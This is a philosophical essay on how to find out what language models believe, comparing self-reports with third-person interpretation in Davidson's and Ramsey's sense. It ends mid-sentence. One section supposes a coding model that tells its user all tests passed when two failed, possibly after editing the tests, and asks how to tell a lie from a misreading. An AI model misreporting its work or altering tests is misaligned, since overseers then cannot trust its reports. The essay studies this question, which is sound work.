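# Third-Person Interpretation and Self-Report as Ways of Finding Out What AI Models Believe

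## What it means to attribute a belief to a language model

To attribute a belief to someone is to say that they take something to be true. People often do this with each other, and now also with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a user might say that the chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday, or an engineer might explain a failed job by saying that the model "believed" a file was still on the disk.

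We can try to find out whether a language model holds a belief by asking it, or by inferring the belief from its answers and choices, as people do with animals or with a witness whose word they doubt. The philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of language on the second approach, which he called radical interpretation. He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, and the results do not always match. To understand why, we need some idea of how a model produces its words and what a belief is.

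### From prompt to text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by its developers through training. It handles text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a prompt, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every token that could come next. The program samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred repetitions.

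Because a language model's tokens are drawn from a probability distribution, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the most likely token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. Each answer is therefore only one sample, and an experimenter who wants to know what a model believes should ask more than once and in more than one way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 different questions about every case, with 500 cases in each of three subject areas.

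The context window is the amount of text that a model can refer back to while it generates more. It works as a kind of short-term memory, which has to contain anything the model has picked up from a conversation rather than from training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates this to an old philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and active ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and may also be actively judging something at this moment. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the standing beliefs and the activations would encode the active ones.

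In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by having people rank alternative outputs and pushing the model towards the kind they rank higher. Both stages make the model's statements about itself harder to interpret. Pretraining text is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can produce sentences like "I'm fairly sure, but I could be wrong" without having observed anything about itself. Post-training may favour such sentences simply because the raters liked their tone.

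### Belief and degree of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for something very ordinary, "the attitude we have when we regard something as true" (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025, *Belief*). What we regard as true is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express the same proposition. Someone can believe a proposition without thinking about it at the time. On a common view, belief doesn't require consciousness either. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues 2025) counts belief and desire among the mental states that we can understand in "metaphysically undemanding terms", but calls for much more caution about attributing conscious experience to a model.

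Beliefs vary in strength, and a degree of belief, or credence, expresses that strength as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The number is usually interpreted through betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise.

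Degree of belief and flat belief do not line up perfectly. Some philosophers think that a person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a degree of belief of 0.9999 that it will lose and still not flatly believe that it will. The same person flatly believes that their son is at school, even though that is less probable. Most experiments on language models measure degrees of belief, so this puzzle seldom matters, but it is a reason to state the threshold when translating "0.8" into "the model believes it".

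A more serious complication is that beliefs do not produce actions by themselves. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also mind getting wet and believe that umbrellas keep water off. So an action never reveals a belief on its own. Suppose a model advises against testing a patient for kidney disease, one of the decisions that Smolin and Wilder studied. The model may give the disease a low probability, or it may give it a fairly high one but put heavy weight on avoiding a needless test. A doctor who disagreed with the advice would want to correct the probability in the first case and the weighting in the second.

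### Three kinds of evidence, and the trouble with text

Evidence about what a model believes comes from its behavior, its statements about itself, and its internal activity. Its behavior includes its answers to questions about the world, as well as its recommendations, bets and moves in games. To study its internal activity, researchers record activations and train small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties from them, such as whether a statement is true.

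Internal evidence alone cannot settle what a model believes, however good the instruments, because nothing in a pattern of activations marks it as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual procedure for finding a belief, in which researchers take a candidate internal state, see which functions it performs, and class it as a belief, a desire or an intention according to which of these typically performs those functions. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what beliefs typically do, and much of what beliefs do is affect behaviour.

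The other two kinds of evidence, testimony and behaviour, have a different problem because a chatbot produces both as text. The sentence "I'm confident the deadline is Friday" can be read as testimony, like a message from a colleague. It then gives some reason to think that the deadline is Friday and that the writer is confident. We can also treat the sentence as behaviour and ask why the model produced it. The model may have found the date in a document, the user may have hinted at Friday, or post-training may have favoured confident wording. Testimony is easy to use, but it is useful only if the speaker is sincere and in a position to know. Treating the sentence as behaviour requires neither assumption, but a single sentence then proves very little because so many explanations fit it.

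Chat software encourages the first reading. A team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that designers model these interfaces on the apps people use to message friends and family. The team argues that this gives users an inaccurate picture of the AI as an ordinary conversation partner.

The value of a model's questionnaire answers depends on whether we read them as testimony about the model or only as examples of its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own character with ratings of how they behaved. Two independent sets of ratings agreed reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. Models that described themselves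 as more guarded did not strike observers as more guarded (the correlation was −0.14), and a model's description of itself as wordy did not predict how many words it produced. These answers are therefore close to worthless as testimony, though they are still good data about how models fill in questionnaires. They also concern character rather than belief, and a model that misjudges its own wordiness could still report accurately whether it expects rain.

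### Three questions about an umbrella

Suppose a model is playing a text adventure. It reads a weather forecast in the game and picks an umbrella from the available items. The person running the game then asks it some questions.

If a language model answers "Will it rain?" with "yes, probably", it gives a first-order answer, meaning one about the world, and the answer is right if it rains. A reply of "70%" to "How likely is rain?" is also a claim about the weather, although it sounds like a report of the model's state of mind. It is evidence of the model's degree of belief only if we assume that the model acts on the same number it reports, and an experimenter can test that assumption.

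The question "Do you believe it will rain?" is about the model. The answer "Yes, I do" is a self-report, and it is true if the model believed it would rain, even if the day stayed dry.

"Why did you take the umbrella?" calls for a more ambitious self-report, because it concerns the cause of a choice. The answer "Because I thought it would rain" can be false even if the model did think it would rain, since it might have taken whatever came first on the list. An outsider can easily check by running the scene again with a dry forecast, or with the list in a different order, and seeing whether the model still packs the umbrella.

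The belief question and the why question both ask the model about itself, but it can answer either without introspecting. *Don't Ask* (2026) repeats a definition by Comsa and Shanahan on which introspection requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report of it, so language that sounds introspective is not enough. A model can answer the belief question by considering the forecast, concluding that rain is likely, and putting "I believe" in front of the conclusion. It can answer the why question as any reader of the transcript would, from the forecast of rain, the fact that someone took an umbrella, and the knowledge that people generally take umbrellas because of rain. Both answers may well be true, but the model would have reached them without consulting anything that an outsider lacks.

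*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests how well various sources predict what models do on nine measures of conduct, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models' self-reports in answer to abstract questions had a mean score of 0.04, while the average of other models' self-reports scored 0.10 and an outside analyst's forecasts scored 0.30. If a model's account of itself drew on its own particular states, one would expect it to predict the model's conduct better than an average of other models' accounts. The self-reports seem instead to contain a stock description of how such systems behave. When the model saw the actual test items, its self-reports scored 0.24, so the result depends a good deal on how one asks.

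### Quasi-beliefs

One objection to attributing beliefs to a language model is that it has no mind and so believes nothing. The objection may be correct, but it can also stop research. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satire by Jessica on a statistics blog, depicts a speaker trying to present a study of medical decisions by language models. When the audience objects to the word "beliefs", the speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors". The audience keeps protesting, and the moderator ends the talk when the speaker has barely begun on the results. Some of the blog's readers sided with the audience, and one fairly pointed out that "belief" invites people to think of the model as a person.

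The disagreement stems from two theories of belief. According to representationalism, believing something means having an internal representation with that content that plays the right role in one's thinking. According to interpretationism, it means behaving in a way that an observer can interpret well by treating one as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires.

Physics or cell biology could in principle predict that a woman will walk into a café and buy a coffee. But the explanation that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it is far simpler and almost as accurate. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes this argument with a very similar example. Interpretationists think that having the belief consists only in fitting such an explanation. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender along with Davidson, accepted that a sophisticated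 enough chess computer would therefore have beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unintuitive. A representationalist would want to examine the computer's internal workings before attributing beliefs to it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when asking whether language models have beliefs, but they mostly discuss the representations.

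Researchers can measure a model's beliefs without choosing a theory of belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people converse with have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that p if an observer with an appropriate scheme of interpretation can interpret its behavior as believing p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating a new term. Most philosophers, he notes, deny that being interpretable in this way is enough for real belief, but they can still agree that a model quasi-believes that the deadline is Friday. Experimenters can test whether that attribution predicts the model's next answer and its next choice, and the results don't depend on which theory of belief is right.

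Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) thinks this standard is too low, and adds that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, and that the term therefore describes a prediction about the current text rather than a psychological state.

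Attributing beliefs to something as simple as a vacuum cleaner seems harmless for measurement, because what matters is how much of a system's behaviour an attributed belief predicts, and a vacuum cleaner has little behaviour to predict. A better objection is that a model's apparent beliefs can change when it is told to play a villain. But often the instruction changes the model's quasi-desires and leaves its quasi-beliefs about the world alone. A model playing a poisoner needs the poisoner's goals, but it also needs to know which substances are poisonous. If its factual answers do change, we should ask whether the belief we measured belongs to the trained model, to one running conversation, or to a character the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder investigate this experimentally. They let a model reason for a while, split the run into several continuations from that point, and compare the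 beliefs they infer from each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during reasoning, which suggests that for some purposes we should attribute them to the single conversation.

### Did the model lie?

The choice of method matters most in practice when someone accuses a model of deception. Suppose a model that writes software tells its user that all the tests passed, when two of them failed. Anyone can establish from the log that the statement is false, but it is a lie only if the model believed it was false. As Smolin and Wilder observe, evaluators who measure deception presuppose that models have beliefs, whether or not they have any way of finding out what those beliefs are.

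The model may have misread the log and need to read more accurately, or it may have registered the failures and reported success anyway, which would be a much worse problem for its developers. Asking the model whether it believed the tests had passed is of limited use, because a lying model would have every reason to give the same answer as one that had misread the log. An interpreter would look at the rest of the model's conduct instead, such as whether it later went back to the two failing functions, edited the tests, or gave a different account in a setting where success didn't matter. A probe might find that the model's activations marked the statement as false while the model was writing it.

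These methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a model believes a given sentence. A developer who trusts the self-report will conclude that the model made an honest mistake, but a developer who relies on the edited tests will not, and may decide against releasing the model.

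## Davidson's method: finding meanings and beliefs together

A developer who sets aside a model's own account and judges by the edited tests is acting as an interpreter, but one who already knows what the model's sentences mean. Davidson asked what an interpreter could find out without that knowledge. Few people ever have to interpret a speaker from scratch, but Davidson cared about the case because he thought that we make the same assumptions as such an interpreter in ordinary conversation, usually without noticing.

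### Quine's linguist and the rabbit

Davidson took the situation from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who called it radical translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist lives among people whose language she has never encountered. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!" In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she reasons that in the speaker's place she would have said "Lo, a rabbit!", so she tentatively translates it that way. She can test the translation by asking "Gavagai?" at other times, with and without rabbits around, and seeing whether people agree.

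Quine thought that such evidence could never single out one translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local word means "same". If she translates that word differently, she can keep a different translation of "gavagai".

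Davidson kept Quine's situation but changed the task, mainly in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). Quine's linguist writes a translation manual, which can correctly pair the German "Es regnet" with the Italian "Piove" without telling someone who knows neither language what either sentence means. Davidson's interpreter instead wants to know under what conditions a sentence is true.

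Quine and Davidson also disagreed about evidence. Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson* that Quine tied translations to the stimulation of a speaker's sense organs, whereas Davidson tied interpretations to things that speaker and interpreter can both observe, such as rabbits and rain. Quine also tried to describe the evidence without psychological vocabulary. Davidson thought this was hopeless and allowed one psychological attitude into the evidence from the start.

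### One observation, two unknowns

That attitude is holding true, or accepting a sentence as true. We can often recognise it before we understand the sentence. A visitor to a foreign court may see a witness nod firmly at a statement and conclude that the witness accepts it, without knowing what it means.

A speaker holds a sentence true because of what it means and what they believe. If "Gavagai" means that a rabbit is there, a speaker who believes that a rabbit is there will hold the sentence true. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) compares holding a sentence true to a vector of two forces, meaning and belief. Similarly, someone who sees only which way a boat drifts can't tell how much of the movement comes from the wind and how much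 from the current.

The problem also arises between people who share a language. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position. But if the light is good and the boat is close, your companion more likely saw the boat clearly and uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. We make such adjustments all the time, usually without noticing that we have chosen between a false belief and an unusual meaning.

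It may be harder than Davidson supposed to detect which sentences a speaker holds true. He argued that an interpreter can attribute holding true early because it is a single attitude that applies to every sentence, so the interpreter doesn't need to make fine distinctions between beliefs. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson’s Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, objects that a nod might equally show that the speaker finds the sentence plausible, probable, or desirable. To tell these apart, the interpreter would need some idea of what the speaker wants and how the sentence bears on it. The objection is a good one, and Davidson's later theory starts from preferences between sentences instead.

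### What Tarski's theory of truth contributes

An interpreter can't list the meaning of every sentence in a language, because a language has infinitely many sentences. Speakers understand sentences they have never heard before by using a limited stock of words and constructions. Davidson therefore began *Truth and Meaning* (1967) with the widely accepted demand that a theory of meaning explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words.

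He found a model for such a theory in the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in 1933 how to define truth for the artificial languages of logic. Tarski required a good definition to entail, for every sentence of the language, a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Philosophers call this a T-sentence. It mentions a German sentence on the left and uses an English one on the right to say something about snow. T-sentences look trivial when both sides are in the same language, but someone who knew no German could learn something from this one.

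A theory of truth generates T-sentences from rules for the parts of sentences. Four rules are enough for a small fragment of German:

1. "Es regnet", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.
2. "Es schneit", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is snowing near that person at that time.
3. Adding "nicht" to either sentence gives a new sentence that is true if and only if the original is not.
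4. Joining two sentences with "und" gives a new sentence that is true if and only if both of them are true.

Suppose someone says "Es regnet und es schneit nicht" at noon. By rule 4, the whole sentence is true if and only if "es regnet" and "es schneit nicht" are both true. By rule 3, "es schneit nicht" is true if and only if "es schneit" is not true. Rules 1 and 2 then imply that the speaker's sentence is true if and only if it is raining and not snowing near the speaker at noon. Since "und" can join sentences of any length, these four rules cover infinitely many sentences.

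Tarski took translation for granted, requiring that the right side of each T-sentence translate the sentence named on the left. Davidson couldn't, because his interpreter is still looking for the translation. He therefore reversed the explanation, treating truth as already understood and using it to explain meaning. At first he required only that the T-sentences be true.

This requirement seems too weak, because "Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, given that snow is white and grass is green. But a theory would have to derive this from rules for the words, perhaps by taking "Schnee" to refer to grass, and those rules would give the wrong result when a German speaker pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". Davidson added that T-sentences have to hold as laws, so they must also give the right result in circumstances that never arise. If snow were blue and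 grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false.

Some bad theories pass even these tests. Ludwig describes an objection from the 1970s in which a critic adds an irrelevant necessary truth to one of the rules. Under the changed Rule 1, for example, "Es regnet" might be true if and only if it is raining nearby and 2 + 2 = 4. The new rule gives the same result as the old one on every possible occasion, although nobody who says "Es regnet" is talking about arithmetic. Davidson replied that the theory must also be the best fit to everything the speaker holds true, within a wider account of the speaker as a rational agent. Any working interpreter would leave out the arithmetic for simplicity, but Ludwig doubts that simplicity always guarantees the right meaning.

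### Kurt and the rain

In "Radical Interpretation", Davidson discusses a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". According to *Davidson*, an online exposition of the paper, the evidence is that Kurt belongs to a German-speaking community and that it is raining where and when he speaks. We can illustrate the whole procedure with an interpreter who knows no German but has learned to recognise when Kurt accepts or rejects a sentence.

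She first looks for the logical words. If Kurt accepts a sentence of the form "A und B" exactly when he accepts both A and B, then "und" probably means "and". If he accepts a sentence with "nicht" when he rejects the same sentence without it, then "nicht" probably means "not". She can learn some of the language's structure from these patterns before she knows what any sentence is about.

Next she turns to sentences that Kurt accepts at some times and rejects at others. She can match these to changes in his surroundings, which she could not do with a sentence like "Schnee ist weiss" that he accepts in all weathers. She tries "Es regnet" on him once a day for six days, with these (invented) results:

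| Day | Weather at Kurt's house | Kurt's response to "Es regnet" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain | Accepts |
| Tuesday | Dry and sunny | Rejects |
| Wednesday | Drizzle | Accepts |
| Thursday | Snow | Rejects |
| Friday | Dry and sunny | Accepts |
| Saturday | Heavy rain | Accepts |

The obvious hypothesis is that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker. On this hypothesis, Kurt was right on five days out of six. The interpreter remembers that on Friday a neighbour's sprinkler was throwing water against Kurt's window. Kurt may have falsely believed that it was raining. Or "Es regnet" may mean that water is falling outside, whatever its source, in which case he made no mistake.

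The second interpretation makes Kurt right all six times, but this is a poor reason to prefer it, because an interpreter can always find a meaning that makes a speaker right every time. For example, "It is raining or it is Friday" also makes Kurt right all six times. It matters more whether the mistake that the first interpretation attributes to him is easy to understand, and it is, because most people who saw water streaming down a window would think it was raining.

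More evidence can decide between the two. The interpreter could take Kurt into the garden, show him the sprinkler under a clear sky, and try the sentence again. If he now rejects it, he was probably mistaken on Friday, but if he still accepts it, the broader meaning becomes more likely. Other German speakers' responses would also help, but less decisively. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his more careful statements Davidson takes the object of interpretation to be one person's speech over a period of time, and Kurt may use the word differently from his neighbours, as the companion did with "yawl".

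Suppose Kurt rejects the sentence in the garden. The interpreter keeps rule 1 and attributes a false belief to him for Friday morning. This belief also helps explain other things he did, such as leaving the house with an umbrella. But if he had kept accepting the sentence, she would have had to change rule 1, and therefore her interpretation of every sentence containing "Es regnet" and some of the beliefs she had attributed to him based on those sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes interpretation as continuing in this way, with revisions to the meanings prompting revisions to the beliefs and vice versa, until the two reach some sort of equilibrium.

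The interpreter leaves sentences like "Schnee ist weiss" until last. By then she has learned some of their words from sentences whose truth varies, such as "Das ist Schnee" and "Das ist weiss", and she can use her rules to work out what the words mean in combination.

### Why the interpreter has to be charitable

The interpreter in this example assumed from the beginning that Kurt usually knows whether it is raining. Without some such assumption, she could learn almost nothing from the table, because she could make any interpretation of a sentence fit by attributing strange enough beliefs to Kurt. For example, "Es regnet" could mean that it is snowing, if Kurt always mistakes rain for snow and snow for something else. This hypothesis fits the whole table, including Friday, as well as the natural interpretation does.

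Davidson breaks this circle with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely consistent and largely right about the world. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain that the principle works by holding belief constant and solving for meaning. If we assume that Kurt is right about the weather, we can use his changing responses to "Es regnet" to work out what he means by it. Once we have an idea of what he means, we can begin to identify when he is wrong.

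In later work, Davidson divided charity into coherence and correspondence. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter should find a good deal of logical consistency in what the speaker thinks. The interpreter relied on this principle in looking for "und" and "nicht", because if the speaker accepted sentences along with their negations, no word would show the pattern of negation. Under the principle of correspondence, she should assume that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as she would in the same position. This principle applies most strongly to simple observations, such as that a rabbit is over there, and more weakly to opinions about history or religion, where a sensible person could easily disagree with her.

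Davidson calls charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory", so he doesn't mean kindness or a hopeful estimate of how clever people are. He argues that an interpreter can't learn a speaker's beliefs in any detail before understanding the speaker's words, and can't begin to understand the words without assuming a great deal about the beliefs. She therefore has to start by assuming that she and the speaker generally agree. She may later attribute any number of particular mistakes to the speaker, but each attribution depends on that background of agreement. For example, we can say that Kurt was wrong about the rain on Friday only because we have already settled that he was talking about rain.

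Richard Grandy proposed a rival in 1973, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter tries to make the links between a speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings as much like our own as possible. The two principles can lead to different interpretations when we would naturally expect the speaker to make a mistake. On Friday, an interpreter who wanted only to make as many of Kurt's sentences true as possible would prefer the meaning that covers sprinklers. Grandy's interpreter would ask what a person like us would have thought on seeing that window, and would conclude that Kurt thought it was raining.

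The principle of humanity gives the better result here, and Davidson came close to accepting it. He had always allowed for errors we can explain, and Ludwig notes that Davidson's later principle of correspondence moves towards Grandy's view. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis, but it matters when applying the method, because an interpreter who only counts agreements will overlook false beliefs that are easy to predict.

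Davidson also drew the much bolder conclusion that nobody we can interpret could be wrong about most things. In one argument, he imagines an interpreter who knows everything. Like any interpreter, she can understand a speaker only by finding wide agreement between the speaker's beliefs and her own. Since all her beliefs are true, most of the speaker's must be true too.

Bennett accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the premise that interpretation always requires wide agreement. He thinks we can make sense of a creature with such bad luck and such poor senses that most of its beliefs are false, even about simple matters. An interpreter who understood how its senses misled it could presumably say what it believed. Bennett thinks Davidson's method needs only the safer claim that if we learn enough about which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, we can reach well-supported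 conclusions about which of them are true. He thinks an interpreter would do well to start by ignoring error, but because this is convenient, not because the alternative makes no sense.

Finding out what someone believes requires only Bennett's weaker version. An interpreter can start from the reasonable assumption that speakers are mostly right, without proving it, and correct it in light of later evidence.

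### How much the evidence leaves open

Even with charity, an interpreter may end up with several theories that fit all the evidence equally well. Suppose Kurt keeps accepting "Es regnet" beside the sprinkler. One interpreter concludes that the sentence means that water is falling outside. Another keeps the original meaning and decides that Kurt believes sprinklers produce rain. If they adjust the rest of their theories to match, both may predict everything Kurt says and does.

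Davidson accepts that such cases will arise. When other people think differently from us, he writes, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" whether the difference lies in their beliefs or their concepts. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of interpretation. It goes further than ordinary uncertainty because, on Davidson's view, no hidden fact about Kurt would show one theory to be right and the other wrong. Ludwig traces this view to the assumption that the evidence available to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about meaning. David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which the interpreter starts with all the physical facts about the speaker.

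Quine had concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what words mean. Davidson drew a milder conclusion by comparing interpretation with measurement. The same temperature is 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, but the two numbers do not contradict each other or make temperature unreal. Some features of each scale are arbitrary, such as where zero is, but the pattern of differences between temperatures does not depend on them. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. Davidson thought that competing interpretations likewise use different sentences to describe the same pattern in a speaker's behaviour.

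On this view, the question "Does Kurt believe that it is raining?" has no answer until we say which interpretation we are using. The second interpreter says yes, and the first says no, because on the first interpretation Kurt believes only that water is falling outside. But taking the meanings from one interpretation and the beliefs from the other can give wrong predictions, just as adding a Celsius reading to a Fahrenheit reading gives nonsense. Suppose we accept the second interpreter's claim that "Es regnet" means that it is raining, and the first's claim that Kurt doesn't think sprinklers make rain. We would then expect him to reject the sentence beside the sprinkler, but he accepts it.

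Ludwig raises a serious difficulty for the comparison. Numbers can represent the same temperatures on different scales because they have more structure than the temperatures do. For the comparison to work, the interpreter's language would also need more structure than the speaker's. But the interpreter is also a speaker, and someone else could interpret her. If her words have definite meanings that an outside observer could not recover, then the observer's evidence doesn't contain all the facts about meaning.

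Davidson later tried to narrow the choice of interpretations by adding a second speaker who reacts to the same object. We could also assume that human beings find the same things interesting, and so talk about rabbits more often than about rabbit parts, which would rule out most of the strange interpretations. But Ludwig points out that the interpreter would then rely on her knowledge of her own thoughts as well as on what she observes about the speaker. That seems acceptable for an anthropologist, but it undermines the more ambitious claim that observing the speaker from the outside is enough by itself.

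### Objections to holism

Davidson's method is holistic. The interpreter tests a whole theory of meaning and belief together and can't check one sentence or belief in isolation. The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that holism would make language impossible to learn. If understanding any sentence required understanding the whole language, a child would have to learn the whole language at once, but children learn a few words at a time.

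Davidson's theory can accommodate this. Its rules concern individual words and constructions, and Davidson insisted that each new word takes time to learn. A two-year-old who knows fifty words speaks a small language, for which an interpreter could write a small theory. As the child learns more words, the old ones become connected to them, and the interpreter may have to revise her account of what the old ones mean. For example, the child may at first use "dog" for cows as well. Dummett's objection would succeed only if a word had to have exactly the same meaning at every stage of learning.

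Dummett also complained that Davidson leaves understanding unexplained. Under Rule 1, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, which doesn't help anyone who lacks the concept of rain. Dummett wanted a theory that explains meaning without presupposing it and shows how speakers display their understanding in their use of language. A post on the scholarly blog *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* suggests that Davidson could agree that understanding has to show itself in use, and that the two really disagree about what counts as showing it. Dummett looks for an ability to recognise when a sentence is true, which is hard to find when the sentence is about something nobody could observe.

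On the wider complaint, Dummett is right that Davidson's theory doesn't explain what it takes to have a concept. The theory can help us find out what Kurt believes, but it assumes an interpreter who already has thoughts of her own and wants to know which of them the speaker shares. Davidson thought that meaning and truth were too basic to define in simpler terms, and he hoped to clarify them by showing how they are related and what evidence bears on them.

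Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticised holism in a 1992 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes Fodor's opposition largely to his wish to defend a certain scientific approach to the mind. A science of the mind would need generalisations that apply to many people, for instance that people who believe it is raining and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. But if the content of a belief depends on all the believer's other beliefs, two people who disagree about anything never share a belief, so no such generalisation could cover them both.

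Davidson need not accept such extreme holism. To have beliefs about rain, Kurt must have many other beliefs, perhaps about water, clouds and getting wet, but he need not share a fixed list of them with everyone else. Two people whose beliefs about rain are similar enough can both count as believing that it is raining. Fodor and Lepore would ask how similar the beliefs must be, and how to measure their similarity if no two people ever share a belief.

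Davidson has no exact answer to this. That is a drawback for a science that needs precise laws about beliefs, but much less of one for an interpreter who wants to understand a particular speaker. She can predict that Kurt will take his umbrella even if she rejects some of his ideas about clouds.

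## Deriving degrees of belief from preferences

Whether Kurt takes his umbrella depends on how likely he thinks rain is and how much he wants to stay dry. Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, combines an agent's degrees of belief with utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent values each possible outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An observer who knew either the utilities or the degrees of belief could work out the other from the agent's choices. But at the start the observer knows neither, which is the same problem that arises with meaning and belief.

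An experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951 shows how the same choices can fit different degrees of belief. They offered people small bets and told them the odds, and none of the subjects always took the option with the higher average payoff. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that the subjects' degrees of belief matched the true odds, and used the choices to work out how much the subjects valued different sums of money. But one could instead assume that every cent was worth the same to the subjects, and use the same choices to work out how they misjudged the odds. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, saw no more reason to accept one assumption than the other.

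### Ramsey's solution

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a solution in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He began by looking for a proposition that the agent considers exactly as likely as its negation.

Suppose Ana wants a concert ticket, and we offer her a choice between two gambles. The first gives her the ticket only if a die lands odd, and the second only if it lands even. If she thought odd more likely, she would take the first gamble. If she doesn't care which gamble she gets, she must think odd and even equally likely, so her degree of belief in each is 0.5. This inference works only if she doesn't care how the die lands apart from the prize. Ramsey would then call the proposition that the die lands odd ethically neutral for her.

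With an even-odds proposition p, we can compare differences in value. Suppose Ana is indifferent between "A if p, D otherwise" and "B if p, C otherwise". Both outcomes of each gamble have probability 0.5, so the probabilities cancel, and, as MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show, we get

U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D),

where U(A) is the utility of A. The step from B to A is worth as much to her as the step from D to C.

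We can now build a utility scale by assigning 0 to getting nothing and 4 to the concert ticket. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree in Celsius. If Ana is indifferent between a cinema ticket for certain and an even chance of the concert ticket or nothing, the cinema ticket has a utility of 2, halfway between 0 and 4. If the same test puts a book halfway between nothing and the cinema ticket, the book has a utility of 1.

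We can then work out her degree of belief in any other event from her choices, without asking her how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the book for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert ticket if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The gamble must have the same expected utility as the book, so prob(rain) × 4 = 1, and her degree of belief in rain is 0.25.

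But suppose the concert is outdoors, and a ticket is worth only 2 to her if it rains. Then prob(rain) × 2 = 1, so she actually gives rain a probability of 1/2. The method gave the wrong answer because the value of the prize depended on the event. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott proves a similar result that doesn't require ethically neutral propositions, so Ramsey's starting point isn't the only possible one.

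The method also requires Ana's preferences to be consistent. For example, if she prefers the concert to the cinema and the cinema to the book, she must prefer the concert to the book. The method doesn't restrict what she wants, but if her choices break rules like this one, no set of utilities and probabilities will reproduce them.

### Dice at Stanford

Davidson worked out the same method at Stanford in the 1950s. He describes it as a rediscovery of Ramsey's result in an interview in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004). He and his colleague Patrick Suppes turned it into a set of axioms closer to what an experimenter can observe. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956), Davidson and Suppes point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, in an earlier and better-known theory, had used numerical probabilities without saying what behaviour would reveal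 them.

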